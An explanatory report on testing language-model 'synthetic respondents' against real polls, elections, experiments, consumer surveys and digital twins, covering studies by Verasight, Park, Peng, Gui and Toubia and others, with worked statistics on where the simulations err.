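In one of these studies, Verasight used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about health care, education, technology, politics and other subjects. The simulated percentage for each answer was off by an average of 14.5 points. The questions had about six possible answers each (305 in total), so the errors added up to roughly 85 points per question. Changing one respondent's answer alters two percentages, so about 43% of the synthetic respondents would have had to answer differently to match the real results. Verasight left out questions that allowed several answers at once because the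 simulations did so badly on them.

For its June 2026 study, Verasight tried to build the strongest system it could, called THESEUS. It drew 1,000 profiles ("agents") of adult citizens from American census records and added facts about each agent's local area. Because census records do not include political views, Verasight used about 15,000 of its own past interviews to predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each agent was to choose each answer to 16 questions, and Verasight weighted the results to match the population, as it would for a normal poll.

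| Question | Mean error of THESEUS (points) |
|---|---|
| Generic ballot | 1.8 |
| Approval of Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third party | 10.1 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

The first two results are about as good as those from a second real poll. When opinion is evenly split, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is off by an average of about 1.3 points through chance alone. Verasight calls the performance on these questions "genuinely impressive".

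It is less clear how much of that success is due to the language model. Verasight notes that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval and in the generic ballot. The agents already had those three traits, which Verasight had predicted from real interviews. An ordinary statistical model with the same inputs might therefore have done as well on these two questions. THESEUS did worst on topics where such traits predict opinion poorly, such as the American operation in Venezuela, which happened after GPT-5.4's training.

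The design also required human data. Verasight puts the price of 15,000 interviews on its own panel at $65,000 to $70,000. A firm that reuses interviews it already owns can spread that cost over many questions, but someone still has to interview people and keep the data up to date.

### More agents, more information and newer models

Verasight compared samples of 500 and 5,000 AI agents and found that the larger sample reduced the mean error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had been random, ten times as many agents would have cut it to about 2.2 points. The result fits Hou and Wang's argument that adding synthetic answers reduces random error but not the model's bias.

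In Verasight's second study, described in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* by Morris, Leff and Enns, the team also told the model whether each respondent had voted in past elections and what they thought of Trump's tariffs. It switched to GPT-5 and had the model reason step by step. Together, these changes improved the estimate for the generic ballot but worsened the one for Trump's approval, and the estimates on immigration stayed far off.

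This is surprising, since extra information about voters normally improves a prediction. Verasight's explanation is that a survey statistician's model learns from data how much each trait matters for a given question, while a language model learns from text in general and may not give a new fact the right weight. For example, a language model given the fact that someone supports the tariffs may infer too much or too little about that person's views on immigration.

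In the June 2026 study, the mean error fell from about 8.0 points to 6.7 when GPT-5.4 reasoned step by step through an agent's party, past votes and news sources before answering. This was the largest improvement from any change Verasight tried. Newer models, combinations of several models and live news did not help, and some made the answers worse.

Verasight also tested a correction from above. It asked a model to research each question and estimate the national result directly, then moved the agents' answers halfway towards that estimate. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* says yes, the corrected probability *p*ᵢ′ satisfies

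log[*p*ᵢ′ / (1 − *p*ᵢ′)] = log[*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)] + *c*

with the same constant *c* for every agent. If the agents average 60% and the direct estimate is 50%, *c* takes whatever value brings the average down to 55%.

The correction helped most on difficult questions about recent events. But if the research step finds a published poll, the final figure is partly a report of that poll, and the thousand agents add little beyond making it look like a survey result. The correction also cannot fix errors in the differences between groups, such as having the wrong group in favour, because it moves every agent in the same direction.

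### Fourteen Senate races

An election gives a cleaner test than another survey because officials count the votes. Researchers can also avoid leakage by fixing their forecast before the election. For the November 2026 midterms, Verasight drew 1,000 profiles for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. It weighted the underlying population data to match the 2024 results and Pew's figures on party loyalty, then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimate each profile's vote. It froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

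Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares these forecasts with averages of real polls from the same day. It measures both against the margin between the two parties in early returns.

| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
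| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives extra weight to large misses. Errors also look larger in a margin than in a vote share. If one candidate's share is 4 points too high and the other's is 4 points too low, the margin is off by 8. The 8.3-point error in these races therefore corresponds to about 4 points in each candidate's share, and is not directly comparable with THESEUS's 1.8-point error on the generic ballot.

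Both methods favoured Republicans too much in general, and both also missed individual states by varying amounts. The two parts combine as

(typical error)² = (average lean)² + (scatter around that lean)²

which gives a scatter of about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. So roughly two-thirds of the gap between the methods, measured in squared error, came from the larger lean. One possible cause is that Verasight had tied its population to the 2024 election, which Trump won, and a model that expects people to vote much as they did last time will miss a shift to the other party. The published results do not settle the point.

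The real polls did better, but not by a wide margin. A difference of one correctly called winner means almost nothing, and 14 races held on one day under the same national conditions are a small sample. Five weeks is also long enough for voters to change their minds, which would make both methods less accurate. The result counts most against the claim that simulations can already replace polls, since partisan elections are close to the best case for a model. It does not rule out using simulations in races that nobody can afford to poll, but Verasight chose competitive races and did not test that use.

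Verasight also generated answers to several questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before its 2026 results were published. This will make it possible to compare generated and real answers on questions other than vote choice, using results that were not available to any model.

Earlier successes with elections look weaker beside this test. Verasight notes that the GPT-3 respondents of Argyle and colleagues matched people's actual votes about 90% of the time. But most Americans who identify with a party vote for it, so knowing each person's party would have been enough to guess most of the votes. Votes are harder to predict for people without a firm party loyalty. The research overview *AI-generated survey data* reports that the method of Argyle and colleagues failed for independents. In 2026, Verasight's largest errors were for independents, young voters and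 people who had not voted in 2024, who often decide close elections.

### What a matching average can conceal

Suppose that half of a city's residents own a car, and that the $9 charge has the support of 30% of car owners and 70% of everyone else. Three very different simulations would all get the city's average right:

| | Car owners | Other residents | City average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual residents | 30% | 70% | 50% |
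| Simulation A | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| Simulation B | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Simulation C | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Simulation A would lead the city to think that car ownership hardly matters, while B would lead it to think that the two groups are almost unanimous in opposing views. If the city trusted C, it would aim its campaign at the wrong half of the population. In general, if group *g* makes up a share *w*<sub>*g*</sub> of the population and the simulation misses that group's support by *e*<sub>*g*</sub>, the error in the average is Σ *w*<sub>*g*</sub>*e*<sub>*g*</sub>. Positive and negative errors cancel in this sum, so the average can be nearly right even when the estimates for individual groups are far off.

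Such cancellation happened in Verasight's tests. In the 2025 study, the best model missed Trump's approval by about 4 points, but it gave approving answers for roughly a fifth of the people who disapproved of him. Because the synthetic sample as a whole still overstated disapproval, the model must have shifted more people toward disapproval than away from it. The average error for demographic groups was about 8 points, and it reached 15 for Black respondents and 30 for the smallest groups. In the June 2026 study, the overall error was 6.6 points, but the errors were 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats.

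Real polls are also less accurate for small groups, but because of sample size. A poll of 1,000 people might include 120 Black respondents, and the pollster can calculate the extra uncertainty from that number or interview more Black people. THESEUS was least accurate for party supporters, who are numerous. In a simulation, therefore, results for larger groups are not necessarily more reliable, and a margin of error calculated from the number of agents does not account for this error.

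Similar averages can also hide too little variation in AI-generated answers. In an early demonstration, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, answer as survey participants with given demographic and political traits, rating how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, but individual ratings varied far less than people's did.

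A narrow spread of answers hides disagreement and makes results look too certain. Suppose half of the public rates a mayor at 20 out of 100 and the other half at 80. A simulation in which everybody says 50 has the right average, but it makes opinion look mild when half the residents strongly dislike the mayor. The standard error of an average is *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *n* is their number. If a model halves *s*, 250 synthetic answers therefore appear as precise as 1,000 human ones. Generating more synthetic answers shrinks the standard error further.

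Researchers often care less about an average than about how two things are related, such as whether people with lower incomes are more worried about crime. They usually measure this with a regression, which estimates how much the answer changes with one trait when the others stay the same. This estimate is called a coefficient. In the example above, the coefficient on car ownership is −40 points for the actual residents, −4 for simulation A, −90 for B and +40 for C. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48% of the coefficients in the study by Bisbee and colleagues were wrong, and many of those had the wrong sign, as in simulation C. A consultant who used such data to decide which residents to reassure would often pick the wrong ones, even though every average in the report was about right.

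GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The study's method is still useful because it checks the spread and the coefficients, which are harder to match, as well as the averages. A vendor who publishes only a comparison of averages has skipped those harder checks.

Change over time is even harder to test. Bisbee and colleagues found that the same prompt gave different results over three months, although the real survey they were imitating had not changed. A company that runs a silicon sample every month may therefore mistake a change in the model for a change in public opinion. A model with fixed parameters, by contrast, shows no change when public opinion changes.

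A single comparison with a poll cannot detect either problem. Even the June 2026 study has this limit, since Verasight compared THESEUS with the pooled answers from ten surveys held between May 2025 and March 2026. The 2.1-point error on Trump's approval is therefore measured against an average over that period. To learn whether a simulation can follow opinion, researchers would have to compare monthly changes in the simulated and polled results.

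### Do models exaggerate or flatten the differences between groups?

Studies disagree about whether simulated respondents exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Smith and colleagues at Pew found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate them. In Verasight's June 2026 study, simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split, and Verasight's Senate test also produced differences that were too small. When Verasight compared its simulated voters with subgroup estimates from the CNN Voter Poll, the correlation was 0.79, so the simulation was mostly right about which way each group leaned. But a correlation doesn't show whether the gaps are the right size. If the true gaps between three pairs of groups are 10, 20 and 30 points and the simulated gaps are 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is still 1.

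In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave three leading models profiles defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models shrank the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about daily life, such as access to services, the differences disappeared. Models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so switching models could change which people a report misrepresents.

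Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers collect the answers. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a measure. A model that must choose one answer for each profile may pick the more likely one every time, as the experiments by Jang and colleagues would suggest. Simulated support would then be 100% among Democrats and 0% among Republicans, a gap of 100 points instead of 20. Verasight avoided this by asking for probabilities, but a model whose probabilities stay near 50% will make the gap too small. Ratto's results also varied by topic within a single study, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation.

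Verasight's method of building agents may also have understated the differences between the parties. It predicted party, ideology and 2024 vote with separate statistical models, each based on demographics and location. Among real people these three traits are closely correlated. Separate predictions could easily create too many Democrats with conservative views and a vote for Trump, and a language model answering from such profiles would place Democrats too near the centre. That error would come from how Verasight built the agents, not from GPT-5.4. Verasight attributes about 3.6 of the 6.6 points of overall error to the predicted traits and the other 3.0 to the language model. This split is only a rough guide, because errors from two sources can partly cancel or reinforce each other.

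A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and still produce too little variety overall. The total variance of a set of ratings is the variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. If two groups of equal size rate a policy at 45 and 55 on average, with a standard deviation of 25 inside each, the total variance is 625 + 25 = 650. If a model moves the averages to 35 and 65 but cuts the standard deviation inside each group to 5, the total is 25 + 225 = 250. The gap between the groups has tripled, while the overall standard deviation has fallen by more than a third. Stereotyping of this kind may explain how a model can both understate disagreement and overstate group differences.

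Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. New policies often affect these people most, and pollsters often find them hardest to reach, which makes simulating their answers especially tempting. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models performed substantially worse for people with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, contrary to the popular idea that models will be most useful for hard-to-reach groups. They also found that reordering the facts in a profile could move the overall result by more than ten points.

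Ratto compared the models with a crude method that assumes every group has the same level of support as the survey found overall, such as 50%. The models' estimates for individual groups were less accurate than this method's. The comparison somewhat favors the crude method, because that method uses the survey's true average, which someone without a survey would not have. But it matches a common situation in business and government, where a team has an overall figure from a real poll and wants a breakdown that the poll was too small to provide. In Ratto's data, that team would have been more accurate assuming no differences between groups than using the models' figures.

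### Do weak systems discredit the method?

Companies that sell synthetic respondents can object that most of these tests used simple systems. Giving a general-purpose chatbot six demographic facts does not test a commercial product built on detailed data about real people. The objection has some merit, and Verasight raised a version of it against its own early work, asking whether its first designs had been too simple to test the approach fairly. When it built THESEUS, the error on highly partisan questions fell by about 60% compared with its first experiments. If one outside team could improve that much in a year, specialists may have improved more. Gallup announced in 2026 that it was studying whether the technology could work for its business.

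Vendors also publish favourable figures. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* reports a mean absolute error of 3.3 points for the company's digital twins, which StatSocial says draw on the behaviour of more than 150 million American adults. The study gives an error of 1 to 3 points for panels recruited at random and 5 to 6 for opt-in panels. StatSocial also promises results in under two hours. If the twins were as accurate on new questions, they would be better than many of the surveys that companies buy today.

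An average error, however, depends heavily on the choice of questions. THESEUS has an average error of about 2 points on Trump's approval and the generic ballot alone, but 6.6 points over all 16 questions. StatSocial's brochure lists Pew, Gallup and the Census among the sources for its comparisons. These organisations publish their results widely, so the results may have been in a language model's training data. Without the full list of questions, and the dates on which the survey results and the simulated answers were produced, a buyer cannot tell whether the 3.3-point error comes from predicting survey results or from reproducing ones already in the training data.

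The published tests also cast doubt on whether better engineering will be enough. In Verasight's first study, o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released while the work was being finished, did worse than the older, small GPT-4o-mini. The Senate forecasts came from a far more capable model but were still less accurate than the polls. Ratto's three models were among the leading ones at the end of 2026.

The obvious next step is to fine-tune a model on survey answers, so that it learns from human data how traits and opinions go together. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* mentions that an earlier study tried this and ran into difficulties. A specialist with more data might succeed where Verasight did not, but a model can only be fine-tuned on questions somebody has already asked. For a new event or policy, as Verasight points out, the company would first have to run the survey that the simulation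 was supposed to replace.

Vendors could answer much of this criticism at little expense. Pollsters ask the public new questions every week, and a vendor could publish simulated answers to questions it did not choose, with separate figures for each group, before the poll results appear. Such a test need not be large. Verasight's Senate forecasts, which were fixed five weeks before the election, used 14,000 simulated voters. A record of 50 such questions would be much better evidence than any comparison with polls that were already public.

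## Tests against experiments, individuals and consumer research

An opinion poll measures how many people hold a view, while an experiment measures how much something changes that number. Suppose a city shows half of a random sample a plain description of the $9 charge and the other half a version that promises new buses. If a model overstates support by eight points in both halves, the errors cancel and the estimated effect of the promise is still correct. This may be one reason synthetic answers have done better at predicting experiments than at matching polls.

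### Seventy survey experiments

The most encouraging results come from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*. They collected 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They then had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative range of Americans shown the same material as the participants, and took the difference in answers between the simulated groups as the predicted effect.

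The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, a demanding comparison because pooling cancels many individual mistakes. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier working paper, summarised by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues in *AI Forecasting*, which means the predictions account for about 72% of the variation in the actual effects (0.85²). The working paper covered a slightly different set of 476 effects and 105,165 participants, so the correlation for the published set may differ a little.

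Leakage does not seem to explain the result, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. Models with openly available parameters also did well, and researchers can keep copies of them to repeat the analysis years later.

GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. It systematically overestimated them, which can happen even when the correlation is high. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, George Gui and Olivier Toubia note that GPT-4's typical error in the working paper was large compared with that of human forecasters.

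Correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many ways of achieving one goal, such as a dozen different letters urging people to get vaccinated. Comparing them is closer to the planner's usual problem of choosing among similar messages, whose effects may differ only slightly. Experts' pooled predictions were about as accurate as the model's in these studies, so the task itself seems hard.

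### Rating new products

Consumer research poses a similar problem, because a company with dozens of product ideas mainly needs to know which ones to develop. Researchers from the consultancy PyMC Labs and from Colgate-Palmolive tested models on 57 surveys about hypothetical personal care products (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*). In each survey, 150 to 400 American participants (9,300 in total) rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy the product.

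When the team asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always gave 3, while most people gave 4 or 5. So the team let each synthetic respondent reply in a sentence or two and converted the text into a rating. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team wrote a reference statement for each rating and measured the similarity *s*ᵣ between the reply and the statement for rating *r*. The probability of that rating is then

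*p*(*r*) = (*s*ᵣ − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / Σₖ (*s*ₖ − *s*ₘᵢₙ)

where *s*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest of the five similarities. Suppose the reply is "I might try it if it were on offer", and its similarities to the five statements are 0.50, 0.54, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.52. Subtracting 0.50 from each and rescaling gives probabilities of 0%, 17%, 42%, 33% and 8%, and an average rating of 3.3. The method therefore keeps the ambiguity of the reply instead of forcing it into a single number.

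The team scored the simulations in two ways. The first score compares the distributions of real and simulated ratings, and equals 1 when they are identical. The second compares the products' average ratings, which a company needs to choose between them. To calculate the second score, the team randomly split each survey's participants into two halves 2,000 times and measured how well the halves agreed across the 57 products. They then expressed the agreement between the model and people as a percentage of the agreement between the two halves.

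| How the ratings were produced | Similarity of distributions | Agreement on products, as a share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o gives a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| GPT-4o writes text, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o writes text, embeddings rate it | 0.88 | 90% |

The paper's best-known figure, 90%, is easy to misread. It means that the synthetic panel was almost as good a guide as a second panel of 75 to 200 people. Suppose the two human halves correlate at 0.64. The synthetic panel then correlates with a human half at 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.58. A perfect predictor of each product's true average would correlate with a human half at √0.64 = 0.80, which is 125% of the correlation between the halves. The synthetic panel's result is still valuable for early screening of ideas.

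The model also seems to have used the content of the product descriptions. A conventional machine-learning model given only participants' traits and broad product features reached just 65%, even though it was trained on half of the surveys and the language models were trained on none.

However, the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the statements may work less well on others. They also tried several models and chose GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave the most consistent responses. Both choices probably made the results look somewhat better. Maier and colleagues add that the models' training data probably included plenty of online discussion of oral care, and that the method would not produce valid preferences in fields with little such text.

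In one of their own experiments, they removed all demographic facts from the prompts for Gemini. The distribution of ratings became more realistic, with a similarity of 0.91, and the ratings matched the human average and the spread between products (4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1). But agreement on which products people preferred fell from 92% to 50%, so a manager who checked only whether the ratings looked human would have picked the worse panel. Without demographic facts, the model apparently rated nearly every product highly and made little use of the differences between them.

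### Intentions and purchases

Even the better panel predicted only what people say they would buy. The products were hypothetical, so there were no sales to compare the predictions with. Participants rated the products 4 out of 5 on average, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that people in such surveys tend to be too positive. They also note that a simulation cannot fully capture some influences on real purchases, such as budgets and exposure to marketing.

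Good agreement with stated intentions does not guarantee good agreement with sales. Suppose the synthetic ratings correlate at 0.7 with stated intent, and stated intent correlates at 0.5 with sales. If *a* and *b* are these two correlations, the correlation between synthetic ratings and sales can lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)]

which here runs from −0.27 to 0.97. If the synthetic ratings predict sales only through what people say, the correlation is *ab* = 0.35. A company can find the actual figure only by comparing old synthetic ratings with the sales of products it went on to launch.

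*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on behaviour with real consequences. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in long surveys and played five economic games for money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each participant.

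On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations built only from demographic facts missed people's choices in the games by an average of 0.27. With the interviews and surveys added, the error was 0.29, about the same as guessing the group's average for everyone (0.28). Participants who played again two weeks later differed from their own first choices by 0.21, so people were fairly consistent, but the simulations did not capture their individual patterns. The simulations also chose the option that earned the most money more often than people did. The interviews and surveys did clearly improve predictions of what participants said about politics, religion and family.

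### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin would let a company ask a known customer new questions without contacting them. Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University ran the broadest public test. They used the Twin-2K-500 dataset, in which each participant had answered 500 questions over four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. Of these, 279 measured personality, 85 measured cognitive ability, and the rest covered demographics, economic preferences, well-known biases and reactions to prices. They then gave the same new studies to each person and their GPT-4.1 twin.

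*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 such studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated was 0.20. At that correlation, a twin's answer accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
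|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between person and twin, as a share of the scale. The twins score 75%, only 12 points more than random answers would. Two and a half hours of personal data hardly raised accuracy but improved the correlation. For example, suppose two demographically similar residents rate the $9 charge at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might give 3 for both, while the twins give 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the twins' answers put the two residents in the right order.

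The twins' group averages missed the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying roughly ten people. That comparison slightly overstates the twins' accuracy, because the average absolute error from surveying *n* people is about 0.8/√*n* standard deviations, which is 0.35 when *n* is about 5.

The low correlation partly reflects how hard people are to predict. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data, plus other participants' answers to the new question. This model needed data from about 180 participants to match the twins, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. A user who wanted only a rough ordering could therefore use the twins instead of surveying about 180 people. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

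### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins differed from the people they were modeled on. They call the first insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer of a model with no personal information, but by 0.252 from the real person's answer.

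The twins were closer still (0.132) to simulations that had only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, a news release on the study published in *Science Advances*, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman rather than a particular one. These comparisons may somewhat exaggerate the problem. People's answers contain chance variation that no prediction can match, so two predictions will often be closer to each other than either is to a person's answers.

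The twins were most accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, a pattern called representation bias. A company that checks its twins on well-off professionals may overestimate how accurate the twins are for other groups.

The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. Compared with the people they were modeled on, the twins more often answered that people can be trusted, were more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A technology company that surveyed twins about its own products would tend to underestimate how much its customers object to them.

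The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and did not show several human biases, except famous ones. For example, they strongly showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. Leakage probably explains the difference.

Park and colleagues found that better data can reduce most of these problems. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, their simulations matched 60.4% of participants' answers using demographics and 72.8% using interviews and surveys together. Participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Picking the most common answer for everyone matches 59.3%, so the simulations using interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and participants'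 own consistency. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, but this figure does not account for the baseline.

The combined data also raised simulated variation from 70% to 87% of the human level and roughly halved six other distortions that Park and colleagues measured. The simulations agreed more often with the person being simulated (73%) than with a generic simulation (64%). With demographics alone, they agreed more often with the generic simulation.

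The two research teams probably got different results because they asked different kinds of question. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but about one answer in ten was still stated somewhere in a transcript, and the model could reasonably infer about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues used unfamiliar studies on a wide range of topics. A twin may therefore predict a person's attitudes fairly well on topics close to what that person has already discussed, but poorly on a new product or policy. Collecting the data also costs money, since Park and colleagues paid each participant $60.

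### Answers that agree too well

Companies also use synthetic respondents to try out questionnaires before giving them to staff or customers. A questionnaire usually measures something like job engagement with several questions, and researchers check that the answers go together. The standard score for this is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions with similar variances and an average correlation of *r̄*, it is

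α = *k r̄* / [1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*]

Six questions with an average correlation of 0.25 have an alpha of 0.67, just under the 0.7 that researchers commonly require. If synthetic respondents answer more consistently and the correlation rises to 0.5, alpha becomes 0.86. A company using these responses would then think its questionnaire was reliable when it needed to rewrite some of the questions.

In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared answers from 37 models with those of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions on organisational change, engagement and performance. Each model received 11 facts about a person, such as age, role and sector, and filled in the whole questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that models tend to produce respondents who are too coherent and vary too little, which inflates measures of reliability. Park and colleagues found the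 same pattern in their American data, where the average correlation between pairs of questions was 0.12 for people, 0.36 for demographic simulations and 0.21 for the best-informed simulations.

The models got some relationships right. Changing a profile from employee to manager shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. But on the study's overall measure of similarity to human data, the best language model scored 0.81, while a simple statistical program that imitated the patterns in other employees' answers scored 0.82. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

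The errors matter most when somebody bases an analysis on the synthetic data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained prediction models on synthetic employees and tested them on real ones. The average *R*² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everybody, while models trained on real employees reached 0.28. They also tested for indirect effects, where one thing affects another through a third, as when attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. Of seven indirect effects that did not appear in the human data, four were statistically significant in the synthetic data, and a consultant could easily base advice on one of them.

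The human sample is small and three-quarters female, and it dates from the first COVID-19 lockdown in spring 2020, so the exact scores may not apply to other workplaces. The models also worked from short profiles rather than detailed personal data. They could rarely reproduce the questions, so leakage is unlikely to have helped them much.

### When a new price changes everything else

Gui and Toubia's warning about unstated conditions, such as the bigger city that a $15 charge might imply, applies even when the model has good information about consumers. Raising the price on a label in a real experiment leaves the shopper, the shop and the rival products unchanged, but raising it in a simulated experiment may change all three.

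They tested this on 40 grocery products with GPT-4o-mini, setting prices between zero and twice the normal level. When they raised a product's price, the model also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and for a competing product's price, and it gave a later expiry date. These inferences are sensible for real shops, where prices tend to move together and stock near its expiry date is often cheap, but they are mistakes in an experiment meant to change only one product's price.

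Let *u* stand for the unstated conditions. The company wants to know how many people would buy if it set the price to *p*:

P(buy | set price to *p*) = Σᵤ P(buy | *p*, *u*) P(*u*)

The model's answer may instead correspond to how many people buy when the price happens to be *p*:

P(buy | price is *p*) = Σᵤ P(buy | *p*, *u*) P(*u* | *p*)

The difference is in the last term. In the second formula, the unstated conditions depend on the price.

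Suppose a company's bag of coffee and its main rival both cost $5, and half of all shoppers buy the company's coffee. For each dollar the company adds to its price, 10 fewer shoppers out of 100 buy its coffee, and for each dollar the rival adds, 8 more do. The company asks a model about various prices without mentioning the rival, and the model assumes the rival always costs the same as the company's coffee.

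| Price of the coffee | Buyers per 100, rival stays at $5 | Revenue | Buyers per 100, rival's price follows | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 60 | $240 | 52 | $208 |
| $5 | 50 | $250 | 50 | $250 |
| $6 | 40 | $240 | 48 | $288 |
| $7 | 30 | $210 | 46 | $322 |

The simulated demand curve is much too flat. It implies that charging $7 would raise revenue by 29%, when it would actually cut revenue by 16%. Nothing in the model's output would look wrong, because the output is a correct answer to a slightly different question.

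In Gui and Toubia's study, demand fell steadily as prices rose among the 991 people who answered the same questions as the model. The model's simulated demand rose at first and then fell, so it was lower for very cheap products than for moderately priced ones. One possible reason is that a very low price suggested old or inferior stock.

Stating the missing conditions, the obvious remedy, can cause new errors. In a test with Coca-Cola that fixed the rival's price, the simulated customers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive, and some prefer Coke. Adding personal traits to the prompts, from 14 up to 30, first reduced the error and then increased it.

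Their preferred remedy, describing the experimental design in the prompt, improved every OpenAI model they tried, by 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the share of people buying fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still far too large for setting a price. Training the model on human answers about other product categories cut the error to 13 points, or to 11 when the prompts also described the design.

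The comparison of prompts is itself confounded, because the original prompt told the model to be a customer and the new one told it to be an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from this change of role. The underlying argument doesn't depend on this test, though, and it may also help explain why GPT-4 did so well on the 70 survey experiments. A model can usually infer little about the rest of a person's life from a reworded message, but it can infer a good deal about a shop from a price.

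### Ranking, direction, size and individuals

Ranking ideas is the best-supported use of simulated answers, because it needs only a reasonable correlation between simulated scores and true appeal. Suppose a company has 20 product ideas and that correlation is 0.6. The best of 20 ideas is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the company picks the idea with the highest simulated score, it can expect that idea's true appeal to be 0.6 × 1.87, or about 1.1, standard deviations above the mean, compared with zero for a random choice. Maier and colleagues suggest using simulations to rank ideas and keeping human panels for the most promising ones. This approach is riskier when the ideas differ in price or in anything else from which a model would infer unstated conditions.

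The evidence that simulations can predict the direction of an effect is good but more mixed. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that differ between circumstances or groups, such as a message that persuades drivers but annoys cyclists. Toubia's earlier digital twins reproduced only about half of the effects in 11 economics experiments. Simulations can also show an effect where there is none. In one of five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, people showed essentially no effect (0.04 standard deviations), but simulations based on demographics gave a significant positive effect and those based on surveys gave a significant negative one. The simulations that included interviews correctly showed no significant effect.

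Simulated effect sizes are not safe to use without correction. Across the same five experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic prompts and 4.9 times too large with the richest data. The simulations still ranked the five effects almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.92 with the richest data). Low variation in the simulated answers explains only part of the overestimate. If those answers vary 70% as much as people's, as they did on the survey questions, a standardised effect grows by a factor of about 1.4 (1/0.7).

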